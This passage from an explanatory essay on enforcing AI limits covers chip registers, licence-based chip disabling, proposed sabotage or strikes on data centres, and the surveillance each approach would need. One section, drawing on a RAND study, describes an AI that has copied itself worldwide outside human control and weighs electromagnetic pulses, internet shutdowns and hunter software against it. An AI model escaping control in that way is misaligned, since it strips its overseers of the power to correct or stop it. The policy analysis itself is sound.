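Under a limit on memory, scientists and engineers who buy machines with large memories for simulations and data analysis might have to register them, even if they have nothing to do with training large models. The limit would also become less effective as developers learned to train capable models in less memory. It would apply only to clusters that governments can find, so it would be of little use without a chip register.

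Restrictions on research would address the cause. Barnett thinks governments would need some to hold AI back for more than a few months. Restrictions that only slowed the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold would still increase the time until 16 chips were enough from under 6 years to about 15. But Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, and even at the slower rate its original limits would stop working sooner than that.

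Slower progress would also make longer training runs worthwhile. At present, a developer that starts a very long run will lose to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Rahman estimates that no run longer than about four and a half months is worthwhile at current rates of progress and investment. Under the treaty, with slower progress and almost no growth in spending, the maximum would be about two years. Inspectors would therefore have to account for small projects that train for much longer than today's developers do. However, a longer project would give whistleblowers and investigators more chances to expose it.

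These restrictions on research would mean losing useful science, including methods that could reduce AI's electricity use. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The restrictions would also give officials power over what researchers may study, which a government could abuse for purposes unrelated to safety.

### No clear warning

Governments would find these costs easier to accept if they knew how long they could safely wait. Barnett argues that they cannot know this, because nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many, predict a model's abilities before training it, or reliably test whether it could build a dangerous successor. Governments might therefore pass the point of no return before they recognise it.

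He therefore recommends acting early, with measures that he considers relatively cheap:

- register existing chips and require new ones to report their location;
- encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips;
- keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection;
- pay for research on monitoring devices;
- make developers report their models' capabilities.

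Uncertainty about the point of no return is not enough to decide when to act. Arguing for restrictions on that basis would have made equal sense ten years ago, and would still make sense if the point had already passed. The argument is most persuasive for steps that impose little burden and that governments can undo, such as chip registers. It is weaker for bans on research, which do harm immediately and may do permanent harm if a field loses its best people.

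Scher and colleagues note that if progress were steady, with the compute needed falling by exactly two-thirds every year, governments would see plenty of signs that their agreement was becoming unstable. They could track how much compute it takes to match older models and tighten the limits in time. A sudden discovery would not give them that chance, and an agreement with little margin could fail within months.

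Plan A treats chip controls as temporary. Astral Codex Ten explains that if a university's computing equipment were ever enough to train a dangerous model, neither power could trust that the other was not hiding a few such machines. Cheap measures could delay that day, but preventing it altogether might require authoritarian methods or a general economic slowdown. The AI Futures Project would rather use the time that chip controls provide to make advanced AI safe before the controls stop working.

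## Could states destroy or disable the chips instead?

A government that cannot track chips, or does not trust their owners, might try to destroy or disable the chips. Owners could agree to scrap them or turn them off, manufacturers could build in a way to disable them remotely, or one state could attack another's data centres. Public debate often fails to distinguish these options, although scrapping chips by agreement resembles ordinary disarmament, while bombing a data centre could start a war.

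### Scrapping chips by agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, online with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty sets the same limits on training and hardware as the draft by Scher and colleagues. The main difference is that a council of 15 states would run the system, mostly by majority vote, so the United States and China would have no veto.

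Under this treaty, owners could destroy AI chips only under the supervision of inspectors, who would approve the method and issue a certificate. Nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could report chips as scrapped and move them to a hidden site.

States have verified the destruction of each other's weapons before. Under START, the United States cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the Arizona desert, where Russian satellites could photograph them. Chips are too small for that, so inspectors would have to check serial numbers on site. They could still be far more certain about a crushed chip than about deleted weights, because the chip can't have been copied beforehand. But they could not be sure that the owner had declared all its chips.

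Governments could also buy chips to destroy them. From 1993 to 2013, the United States bought uranium that had been taken from dismantled Russian warheads and diluted to make fuel for power stations. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would have cost about $660 billion at $30,000 each. Buying only small clusters would cost much less. The treaty's notes put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 clusters of that size would have cost about $5 billion.

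Turning chips off is easier to accept than destroying them because the owner can turn them on again later. Both draft treaties would require it wherever inspectors could not rule out banned training. Barnett describes it as a last resort for states that do not trust more sophisticated monitoring. They would cut the power and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The owner would then lose the income from inference as well as the ability to train.

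It is also a weak guarantee if relations break down. A government that expelled the inspectors and restarted 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Other states would have to notice and respond within that time. If the government had destroyed its chips, it would first have to obtain new ones.

States could also leave existing chips alone and stop making more. Barnett and colleagues call this a chip production moratorium. They rate verified factory closure as ready for use, since satellites and electricity records can show whether a factory is working. They cite 2025 forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow a hundredfold by 2030. On those forecasts, a moratorium could prevent much training if it came early enough.

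They suggest that this might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on existing chips or research. That looks optimistic, because if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, after five years each existing chip could do work that now takes 243. Chips wear out, but not fast enough to offset gains of that size.

### Switching chips off from a distance

A switch in a data centre's power supply is simple, and Barnett and colleagues rate controls of this sort as technically ready, but only whoever controls the building can use them. A foreign government would need a mechanism inside the chip, and Barnett and colleagues judge that no working prototypes of such mechanisms exist.

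One design gives each chip a licence that expires. The chip checks for a message signed with a secret key, works for a fixed period and then stops until it receives another. This is safer than a chip that turns off on command, because a smuggler could block the command by keeping the chip offline. Barnett suggests tying the licence to location, so that a chip must prove where it is before it runs.

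The licence would have to be short. With a 30-day licence, an owner of 100,000 H100s could expel the inspectors and still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP before the chips stopped. Even a one-day licence would allow more than three times the computation that the treaty permits in a single run. But with short licences, a fault in the licensing system could quickly stop the chips that hospitals and banks depend on. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep banned chips running indefinitely.

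Buyers also have reason to distrust chips that a foreign government can disable. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips did not have kill switches and should not have them. The United States and China could require both governments to sign every licence, but either could then shut down much of the other's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. Adding a disabling mechanism to new chips would also not affect the millions already sold without one.

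Developers might instead build the restriction into the model. Barnett and colleagues mention models that run only on particular hardware, so a thief could do little with the weights alone. They consider this idea, too, far from ready. It might help developers that want to keep their models closed, but those that want everyone to use their models would have no reason to adopt it.

### Proposals to attack data centres

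Yudkowsky made the best-known call for military enforcement in an article for *TIME* in March 2023. He wanted governments to agree to shut down all large AI clusters and training runs, with no exception for their own armed forces, and to track every AI chip sold. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

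The article did not specify how large a cluster would justify an attack, who would decide, or what warning the target country would get. It also argued that stopping large training runs was worth some risk of nuclear war, which many readers took as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant conventional weapons. He was concerned that a nuclear-armed country might expect to keep its cluster by threatening to retaliate, and that a war could start if the country was wrong.

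The draft treaty published with the book is much more specific. It would let any member take "protective actions" on credible evidence that someone was building, or about to build, superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The target could be another member, a country that had left or one that had never joined. The member taking action could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

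The attacker would normally have to try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but could skip them in an emergency. It would not need the council's approval or have to warn the target. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but could delay publication until security allowed. It could not annex territory or overthrow the government, and it would have to stop once inspectors certified that the banned work had ended. The council would review the attack afterwards and could call for sanctions if it found the attack unjustified.

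This power is broad because the treaty presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted computation. A country that never signed the treaty could therefore become a target by training the kind of model that thousands of people already use.

The legal argument is also weak. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to armed attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before it is attacked, and few would call training a model an armed attack. Members could promise not to retaliate against one another, as the draft requires, but they could not give up the rights of a country that had not joined.

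*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that, without a treaty, the great powers deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

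States would target a rival's most advanced AI project. Sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference in training, and could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and then to physical attack. Each power would explain in advance what it would not tolerate and how it might respond, but would not warn the target about a particular covert operation. Barnett and colleagues point out that for smaller groups, the plan relies instead on export controls on chips and better security for weights and research secrets. The threat of sabotage is therefore not meant to stop someone from publishing an ordinary open-weight model.

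### Would the threat of sabotage deter a rival?

The deterrence argument depends on four claims:

- rivals can see a dangerous project;
- they can do it serious damage;
- the state running the project believes that they will;
- the conflict that follows stays limited.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a dangerous project would be hard to hide. It would need huge data centres and employ many people, and AI companies have not protected their communications well against foreign spies. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that intelligence agencies might miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed no unusual hardware, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it.

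David Abecassis, one of Barnett's co-authors, argued that the proposal needed clearer limits, set well before a project became dangerous. In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja said the development to prevent was AI research that runs without people. That gives spies something specific to look for, but developers automate their research gradually, so no single step may seem large enough to justify an attack.

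Damaging a project looks easier than finding one. Chips training a model together depend on constant power and cooling, and an intruder who subtly corrupted the calculations might waste weeks of work before anyone noticed. But sabotage may not do enough damage in time. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which defends the idea of a treaty with sabotage as a backstop, concedes that a state might race ahead if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other countries that doubted the sabotage would work might then abandon the treaty and join the race.

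The MIRI team mainly proposes keeping chips out of such countries beforehand. A government with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, which leaves little time for sanctions or diplomacy. With 10,000, it would need more than nine months. Export controls would therefore give other states time to try milder measures, and might make an attack unnecessary.

Whether anyone would believe the threat is harder to judge. Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force, in which case the threat would deter nobody. But he argues that leaders frightened enough to stop their own country's AI development would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. This argument works better for a treaty than for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan. Under their plan, the state making the threat keeps developing AI, so the threat may look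 like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at the think tank RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the harm occurs, on evidence that may be secret or wrong. Each side also has a reason to attack early, because a project becomes more dangerous as it nears completion.

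Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose two main ways to limit the conflict. States would begin with covert, reversible sabotage, and would build their data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people. But Colossus 2 is in Memphis, and a cyberattack on such a site's electricity supply could also cut off homes and hospitals. The victim might also respond elsewhere, for example by attacking satellites or ships.

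Nuclear powers have sometimes fought without escalating to nuclear war. India and Pakistan, for example, struck each other's territory for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire. But few governments would want to rely on the same restraint every time a rival started a large training run.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare its armed forces to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to restrict the pace of AI. This strategy avoids the need to threaten anyone's data centres, but it accepts that dangerous models will exist.

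### What survives an attack

Data centres are large, fragile buildings, and some have already been attacked in war. On 1 March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. It warned that recovery would be slow and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could restart without waiting for repairs.

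Early in the Russian invasion of 2022, a missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre, but Ukraine had already been moving its records to commercial data centres elsewhere in Europe. An AI developer could protect its weights the same way, and even a model as large as Kimi K3 is much smaller than a government's records. If the developer also keeps intermediate versions of a model in training at another site, bombing the main site erases only the training progress made since the last save, and training can continue as soon as the developer finds other chips.

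How long it takes to replace destroyed chips depends on whether anyone will sell new ones to the victim. 100,000 H100s would be less than 0.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer with willing suppliers could probably replace that many fairly soon. Building somewhere to put them would take much longer. A country under a strict embargo might need years to replace the chips. An attack on a data centre therefore achieves little unless the attacker and its allies can also stop the victim from buying more.

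Attacks on chip factories would have longer-lasting effects, because a factory takes years to build and only a few firms can equip it. Barnett and colleagues say a state could impose a production moratorium on its own as a last resort. But most of the world's leading chips come from Taiwan, and destroying factories there would cut off the supply of chips to the attacker and its allies as well as its rivals.

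The MIRI team cites Iran's nuclear programme, which foreign governments have repeatedly sabotaged, as a model for dealing with a country that breaks the rules. Those attacks are better evidence that sabotage can delay a programme than that it can stop one. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. In June 2025 the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites, and estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran's surviving scientists still knew how to enrich uranium.

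People could keep using existing AI models even after far heavier destruction. Suppose states somehow destroyed 99% of the AI chips that existed at the end of 2025. The remaining 220,000 H100-equivalents could still run more than 9,000 copies of Kimi K3, each using three servers with eight H100s. A single owner of all the remaining chips could also train a new model with 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

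### Extreme measures against an escaped AI

The most drastic proposals concern an AI that has copied itself around the world and is acting outside human control. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if such an AI threatened humanity or the survival of the government. Vermeer told Vox that people in these discussions put forward "wild options as viable possibilities". He assesses three: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and software used to combat the AI.

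He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, though he thinks they would probably be better than the global ones where specific targets can be found. He also leaves out missile strikes on computing and power infrastructure, because they would be hard to extend to the whole world. His study therefore does not assess bombing a single known data centre.

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and many data centres are made of materials that give some protection. Barnett adds that some have shielding designed for the purpose.

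Each explosion's pulse would also be strong over only a limited area. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of its own mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers would probably think a nuclear war had begun and might retaliate with their own nuclear weapons. Even if they did not, the pulses could wreck the power and communications systems that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

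Shutting down the internet would cause less physical destruction, but the network has few central points to attack. Vermeer considers three methods:

- **Disrupting routing.** The large networks that carry most traffic could stop announcing the routes to one another. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Disabling the address system.** Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers that help computers translate website names into numerical addresses. Computers keep copies of these addresses, so most lookups would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
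- **Cutting physical connections.** The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry some of the rest.

Any of these might stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies, but none would delete it. People would then have to remove it from every infected machine without using the internet to organise the work, while hospitals, banks and transport systems struggled to operate.

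The third option is to release software against the AI. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the processing power the AI needed. Another would hunt for copies of the AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because governments could run the hunters on whole data centres, while the AI would have to steal its computing power. But nobody has shown that either type would work, and a hunter capable enough to defeat the AI might itself escape control.

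Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, even if a government accepts enormous damage. He recommends that states put most of their effort into preventing such a crisis. He also recommends that they plan a joint response in advance, because coordinated local action would probably achieve more than one country trying to act everywhere. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the impossible cases, responding afterward would be too late, so he wants governments to invest immediately in limiting what an AI could attack.

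These measures would be even less useful against people who already have a dangerous open-weight model. An internet shutdown would prevent new downloads for a while, but anyone with the weights and a suitable server could keep running the model offline. An electromagnetic pulse might destroy the server, but an unplugged drive holding a copy of the weights could easily survive because it has no long cables to pick up the energy.

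## How much surveillance would each approach need?

Enforcing any hard limit requires some surveillance. Even a government that only threatens to bomb foreign data centres has to find out what happens inside them. Officials would need to watch perhaps a few dozen companies to license the publication of weights, but removing a published model completely might require them to check every computer that could run it.

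The table compares six approaches, assuming that a government wants each one to work as completely as it can.

| Approach | Whom officials would watch | What they would collect | New powers | Would it reach private citizens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing published weights | Download platforms, hosts, cloud customers, and eventually anyone with a suitable machine | Uploads and downloads, what rented servers run, the contents of private drives | Blocking orders, a crime of possession, wide powers to search devices | Yes |
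| Licensing publication | Developers of large models and the platforms that carry them | Size of training runs, test results, planned releases | Power to forbid publication in advance | Rarely, unless they publish modified models |
| Monitoring data centres | Chipmakers, chip buyers and data-centre owners | Number and location of chips, power use, network traffic, declared jobs | Compulsory registers, entry for foreign inspectors, power to turn chips off | Not directly, though inspectors might see customers' data |
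| Monitoring inference | Companies that run models, their users, and owners of small clusters | Either which model is running, or users' requests and the answers | Compulsory filters, or chips that run only approved models | Yes, if the filters read requests |
| Restricting research | AI researchers, their employers and chip designers | Code, experiment records, unpublished papers, interviews | Bans on topics, review before publication, search warrants, monitoring software | Yes, mainly researchers |
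| Deterring by attack | Foreign governments, their AI projects and the staff | Satellite images, intercepted messages, financial records, spies' reports | Authority to sabotage or attack | Few at home, more abroad |

A government that wanted only to deter casual users could rely on public listings and company records. It would need to search people's drives only if it also tried to stop the last few users.

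Licensing, which looks like the lightest approach, could require broad surveillance because people who retrain a model and upload the result are publishers too. If licences covered modified versions, officials would have to deal with students and hobbyists as well as large companies. They could exempt small modifications, but that would also exempt removing a model's safeguards.

Deterrence needs little new surveillance because intelligence agencies already intercept messages and study satellite images. Most of the people these agencies watch live abroad and have little legal protection from them. Mistakes would do more harm than under the other approaches, because a government that misread the evidence might attack a harmless data centre.

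### Chip rules and controlled medicines

Much of the public argument about surveillance is about monitoring chips. In July 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered critics who had called Plan A an Orwellian dystopia. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation, would require chip factories, chip buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would list basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database.

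Alexander compares this with the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make them and the pharmacies that sell them also have to register, accept inspections and guard against theft. He writes that doctors and patients find the system extremely annoying and sometimes suffer shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and people who have nothing to do with these medicines hardly notice the rules. He thinks chip factories would be easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

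Alexander expects Plan A to raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile. This estimate is based on rough guesses by him, a chip expert and the AI model Claude Fable. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. Plan A would ban large companies in both countries from training new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander considers a real loss of freedom. But he says the ban would involve no surveillance, because nobody would search people's computers for old models.

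The comparison with controlled medicines is fair for factories and data centres, but it overstates how much chip rules would track individuals. Pharmacies record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that doctors across the state can consult, so the government has records on private patients, whereas most people would never appear in a register of AI chips.

However, controls on medicines stay unobtrusive only when few people can make the product. Criminals learned to make methamphetamine from pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in ordinary cold medicines, so since 2006 Americans have had to show identification and sign a log to buy those medicines. Alexander himself mentions that the ban on cocaine led to raids on homes and searches in the street. His conclusion about chips therefore holds only if nobody has published a model too dangerous to leave in circulation and training such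 a model still takes a large cluster.

### If a dangerous model is already public

Suppose that an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3 turned out to be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A register of large data centres would not stop people from running it on a single server. A government determined to prevent its use would have to extend its monitoring in stages:

1. **Platforms and hosts.** It would order download sites to remove the model and commercial hosts to stop running it.
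2. **Cloud customers.** Cloud companies would have to check what people run on rented servers.
3. **Owners of small servers.** Officials would have to register and inspect every machine with enough memory, including those in universities, hospitals and small firms.
4. **Personal computers.** If someone compressed the model enough, or taught a smaller one its dangerous abilities, it would run on a laptop. Police would then have to search or scan private devices.

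The government could stop at any stage and accept the remaining risk. The first stage would intrude very little, while the last would intrude on almost everyone and still miss hidden copies.

Instead of scanning devices, a government could require manufacturers to build computers that block banned models. The nearest precedent is digital rights management, the cryptographic checks that publishers use to prevent unauthorised use of films and software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that digital rights management has a poor record. A working block on AI models would send no private files to the police, but it would let whoever kept the list of banned models decide what programs people could use.

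Plan A avoids searching private computers by leaving published models alone, which means accepting whatever those models make possible. In July 2026, Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends continued. Developers could then publish models of that strength for about three years before Plan A's ban began, and people could keep using them afterwards.

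### If training takes fewer chips

The second condition gradually stops holding as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training. A register that at first covers only large data centres would later have to cover clusters of 16 AI chips, then single AI chips and eventually gaming computers.

A hardware limit could fall to the level of a single gaming card within a few years. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, does roughly a fifth as much arithmetic as an H100. If a limit of 16 H100s had to fall threefold every year to keep pace with better algorithms, it would reach one RTX 5090 after about four years. If restrictions on research slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 11 years. The card has much less memory than an H100, so in practice the limit might take longer to fall that far.

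Once the register covered consumer graphics cards, it would include architects, film editors and teenagers who play games. Officials could record each sale, as pharmacies do with cold medicine, but the record would not show what the buyer did with the card. To find that out, officials would need monitoring software in people's homes or regular access to their machines.

Plan A's fallback, making consumer chips that cannot train AI, would be much less intrusive than inspecting homes. But people would keep the chips they already own, and the new ones might be worse for scientific work.

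### Watching researchers

Restricting research would slow the fall in the number of chips needed, but officials would have to monitor people who work mostly with ideas. Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce these restrictions. The least intrusive is to protect and reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

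Other measures would change how researchers work. Companies would use software to record what staff do on their work computers, and outside inspectors would oversee the monitoring. Some researchers might have to work in secured rooms without their phones, and officials would review their plans before they started and their papers before publication. An AI could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations to the inspectors, which would protect trade secrets if the AI was reliable and nobody could trick it.

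To find secret projects, officials could search researchers' homes and computers under a warrant, question them with lie detectors, or pose as recruiters to see who would join an illegal project. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve the warrants. This would make it harder for a government to protect its own secret project, or for a foreign power to search anyone it liked.

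The number of people affected depends on how officials define a risky researcher. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate, but including every software engineer and AI chip company employee would raise it to tens of millions. A narrow definition would exclude most programmers but might miss an outsider who finds a new method.

Small experiments make enforcement harder. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Officials would therefore have to rely heavily on watching people and deterring them with the threat of prison. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative.

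If AI systems take over most research, governments could monitor them instead of human researchers. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to that. But the same models would answer private users, so filters for forbidden research would have to scan those users' conversations too. A researcher using an unmonitored server would avoid the filters.

Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greatest with warrants, device monitoring and review before publication, because officials could use them against journalists as easily as against programmers. A whistleblower hotline gives officials much less power.

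### What inspectors could check without reading everything

Countries that accept data-centre inspections will want to protect military secrets, trade secrets and customers' data. Article VII of the draft treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares published with their book would let an international agency continuously verify how owners use their chips. A note on the article recommends narrow methods where possible. But the list of methods is open-ended, and the agency's technical staff could add to it.

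Engineers have proposed ways to answer a specific question without showing inspectors everything on the chips. The table draws mainly on Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | What inspectors would learn | What could stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How many chips the site has, whether any leave, and what the building looks like inside | Code, weights and users' data |
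| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | The exact address and what the chip is doing |
| Measuring power use and network traffic | Whether the activity looks like training or inference | The content of the work, though not how busy the company is |
| Rerunning declared work in a data centre both sides trust | Whether the work matches the declaration | Code and data, if the trusted centre does not leak |
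| A secure processor beside each AI chip | Whether the chip's memory matches the declared job | Everything else, if nobody breaks the processor's security |

The methods that protect privacy best are the least ready. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but thought engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Despite Britain's pilot with Anthropic, nobody has yet shown that a complete system would resist a hostile state.

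Inspectors can make up for missing technology by getting more access. For example, if power readings are not enough to tell what a chip is doing, inspectors can ask for temporary access to the code and learn what each type of job normally looks like. An agreement that started soon would therefore be more intrusive than one that started after better devices were available.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit published a high-level design for monitoring AI training, which supporters of monitoring sometimes cite as evidence that inspectors could verify training without violating privacy. Shavit wrote that the design had several open problems and might need weaker guarantees if nobody could solve them. Critics add that even if a design that protects privacy works, governments may choose a cheaper one that reveals more.

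That fear is reasonable. Alexander defends Plan A but worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it. A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring both countries to approve any change to the monitoring software. This would stop one government from quietly expanding the monitoring on its own, but it would not protect citizens if both governments wanted to expand it.

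Privacy technology also does not determine what officials may search for. They could use a filter that returns only "yes" or "no" to find instructions for making a virus or plans for a protest. Checks for large training runs carry less of this risk, because inspectors can do them without reading anyone's requests to a model. Checks for misuse require reading those requests, unless the state settles for knowing only which models people run.

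If inspectors checked only which models were running and compared them with an approved list, users' conversations would stay private. Scher writes that today's proprietary chips and software make it hard to prove which model a chip is running. Officials would also have to be sure that every approved model was harmless, and no current test can establish that.

### Companies that monitor their own users

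AI companies already monitor what people ask their models. Astral Codex Ten quotes an account of a mass shooter who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter over posts that described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to explain how they handled such cases.

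Alexander uses the case to argue that the surveillance people fear from Plan A already exists. He adds that Plan A would reduce it, because the plan calls for consumer AI services to keep no data about their users. Companies could still run automatic filters during a conversation, but they could not search old conversations when a new threat appeared.

He shows that people tolerate a good deal of monitoring, but monitoring by a company differs from monitoring by the state. OpenAI can close an account or call the police, but it cannot arrest anyone. A customer who dislikes its policy can use a competitor or run an open-weight model at home. If a government required every provider to apply the same filters and banned private copies, that customer would have no legal alternative.

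The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, generally does not restrict a company that chooses to search its own systems. If the law required the search, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government and apply the amendment to it. American law already makes this distinction for child abuse images, requiring companies to report those they find but not to look for them.

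Making voluntary monitoring compulsory would require little technical change. Scher notes that many AI companies already use filters to detect forbidden requests and could easily add a new category. Proving to a foreign inspector that the filters cover every conversation would be much harder. Users can also disguise requests to avoid detection.

Even an accurate filter would expose many innocent people to scrutiny. If a service handled a billion requests a day and the filter wrongly flagged one innocent request in 100,000, human reviewers would get about 10,000 innocent requests a day. If ten of the billion came from people trying to build a weapon, the reviewers would get at most ten real cases among them. A company might just refuse to answer the flagged requests, but if the police received them too, thousands of people could come under suspicion every day.

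### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Some people think even this much surveillance might be too little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

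Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing and cooperating. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists could not keep the method secret for long, because others would rediscover it. The materials would be too common for governments to remove. Harsh punishments would deter most people, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. To survive, states would have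 to catch these people while they were still preparing.

Bostrom describes one way to do it, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings as they arrive. If the software flags something suspicious, an official looks at the recording and can send the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, covering everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output. He adds that a state might have to build the system in advance, because it might have only hours or days of warning.

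A small open-weight model that let anyone start a pandemic would be close to Bostrom's example. The files would already be everywhere, ordinary computers could run them, and a single success could kill millions. A model that needs an expensive server is less dangerous in this sense because fewer people can use it. But Bostrom also points out that a technology can be dangerous without being very easy to use if one success is enough: if five semi-skilled people could make a virus able to kill billions by working for a year, some group would probably do it within a few years.

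This reasoning helps explain why partial enforcement would disappoint him. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new technology will let each of them kill a million people or everyone, and in the second case one remaining person would be enough.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also does not decide whether surveillance would do more good than harm. He acknowledges that it could protect a despot from rebellion, let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual lives or opinions, and make everyone afraid to say anything provocative.

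He also suggests narrower measures, which may suit many dangers from AI better. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for all laboratories, so that no laboratory needed its own machine. A model's instructions for making a virus would then be less useful to a criminal, and police would not have to examine anyone's computer. This works only where an attacker needs something that few suppliers provide, whereas a cyberattack may need only a computer.

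### Objections to Bostrom

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rival view he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to discover a technology that makes its destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and international cooperation stay as weak as they are. He says many technology enthusiasts take this for granted, as he did for most of his life, but he has come to doubt it.

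He is still very reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are alternatives. One idea he explores is "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees that people keep their privacy and other freedoms. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to do its customers little harm.

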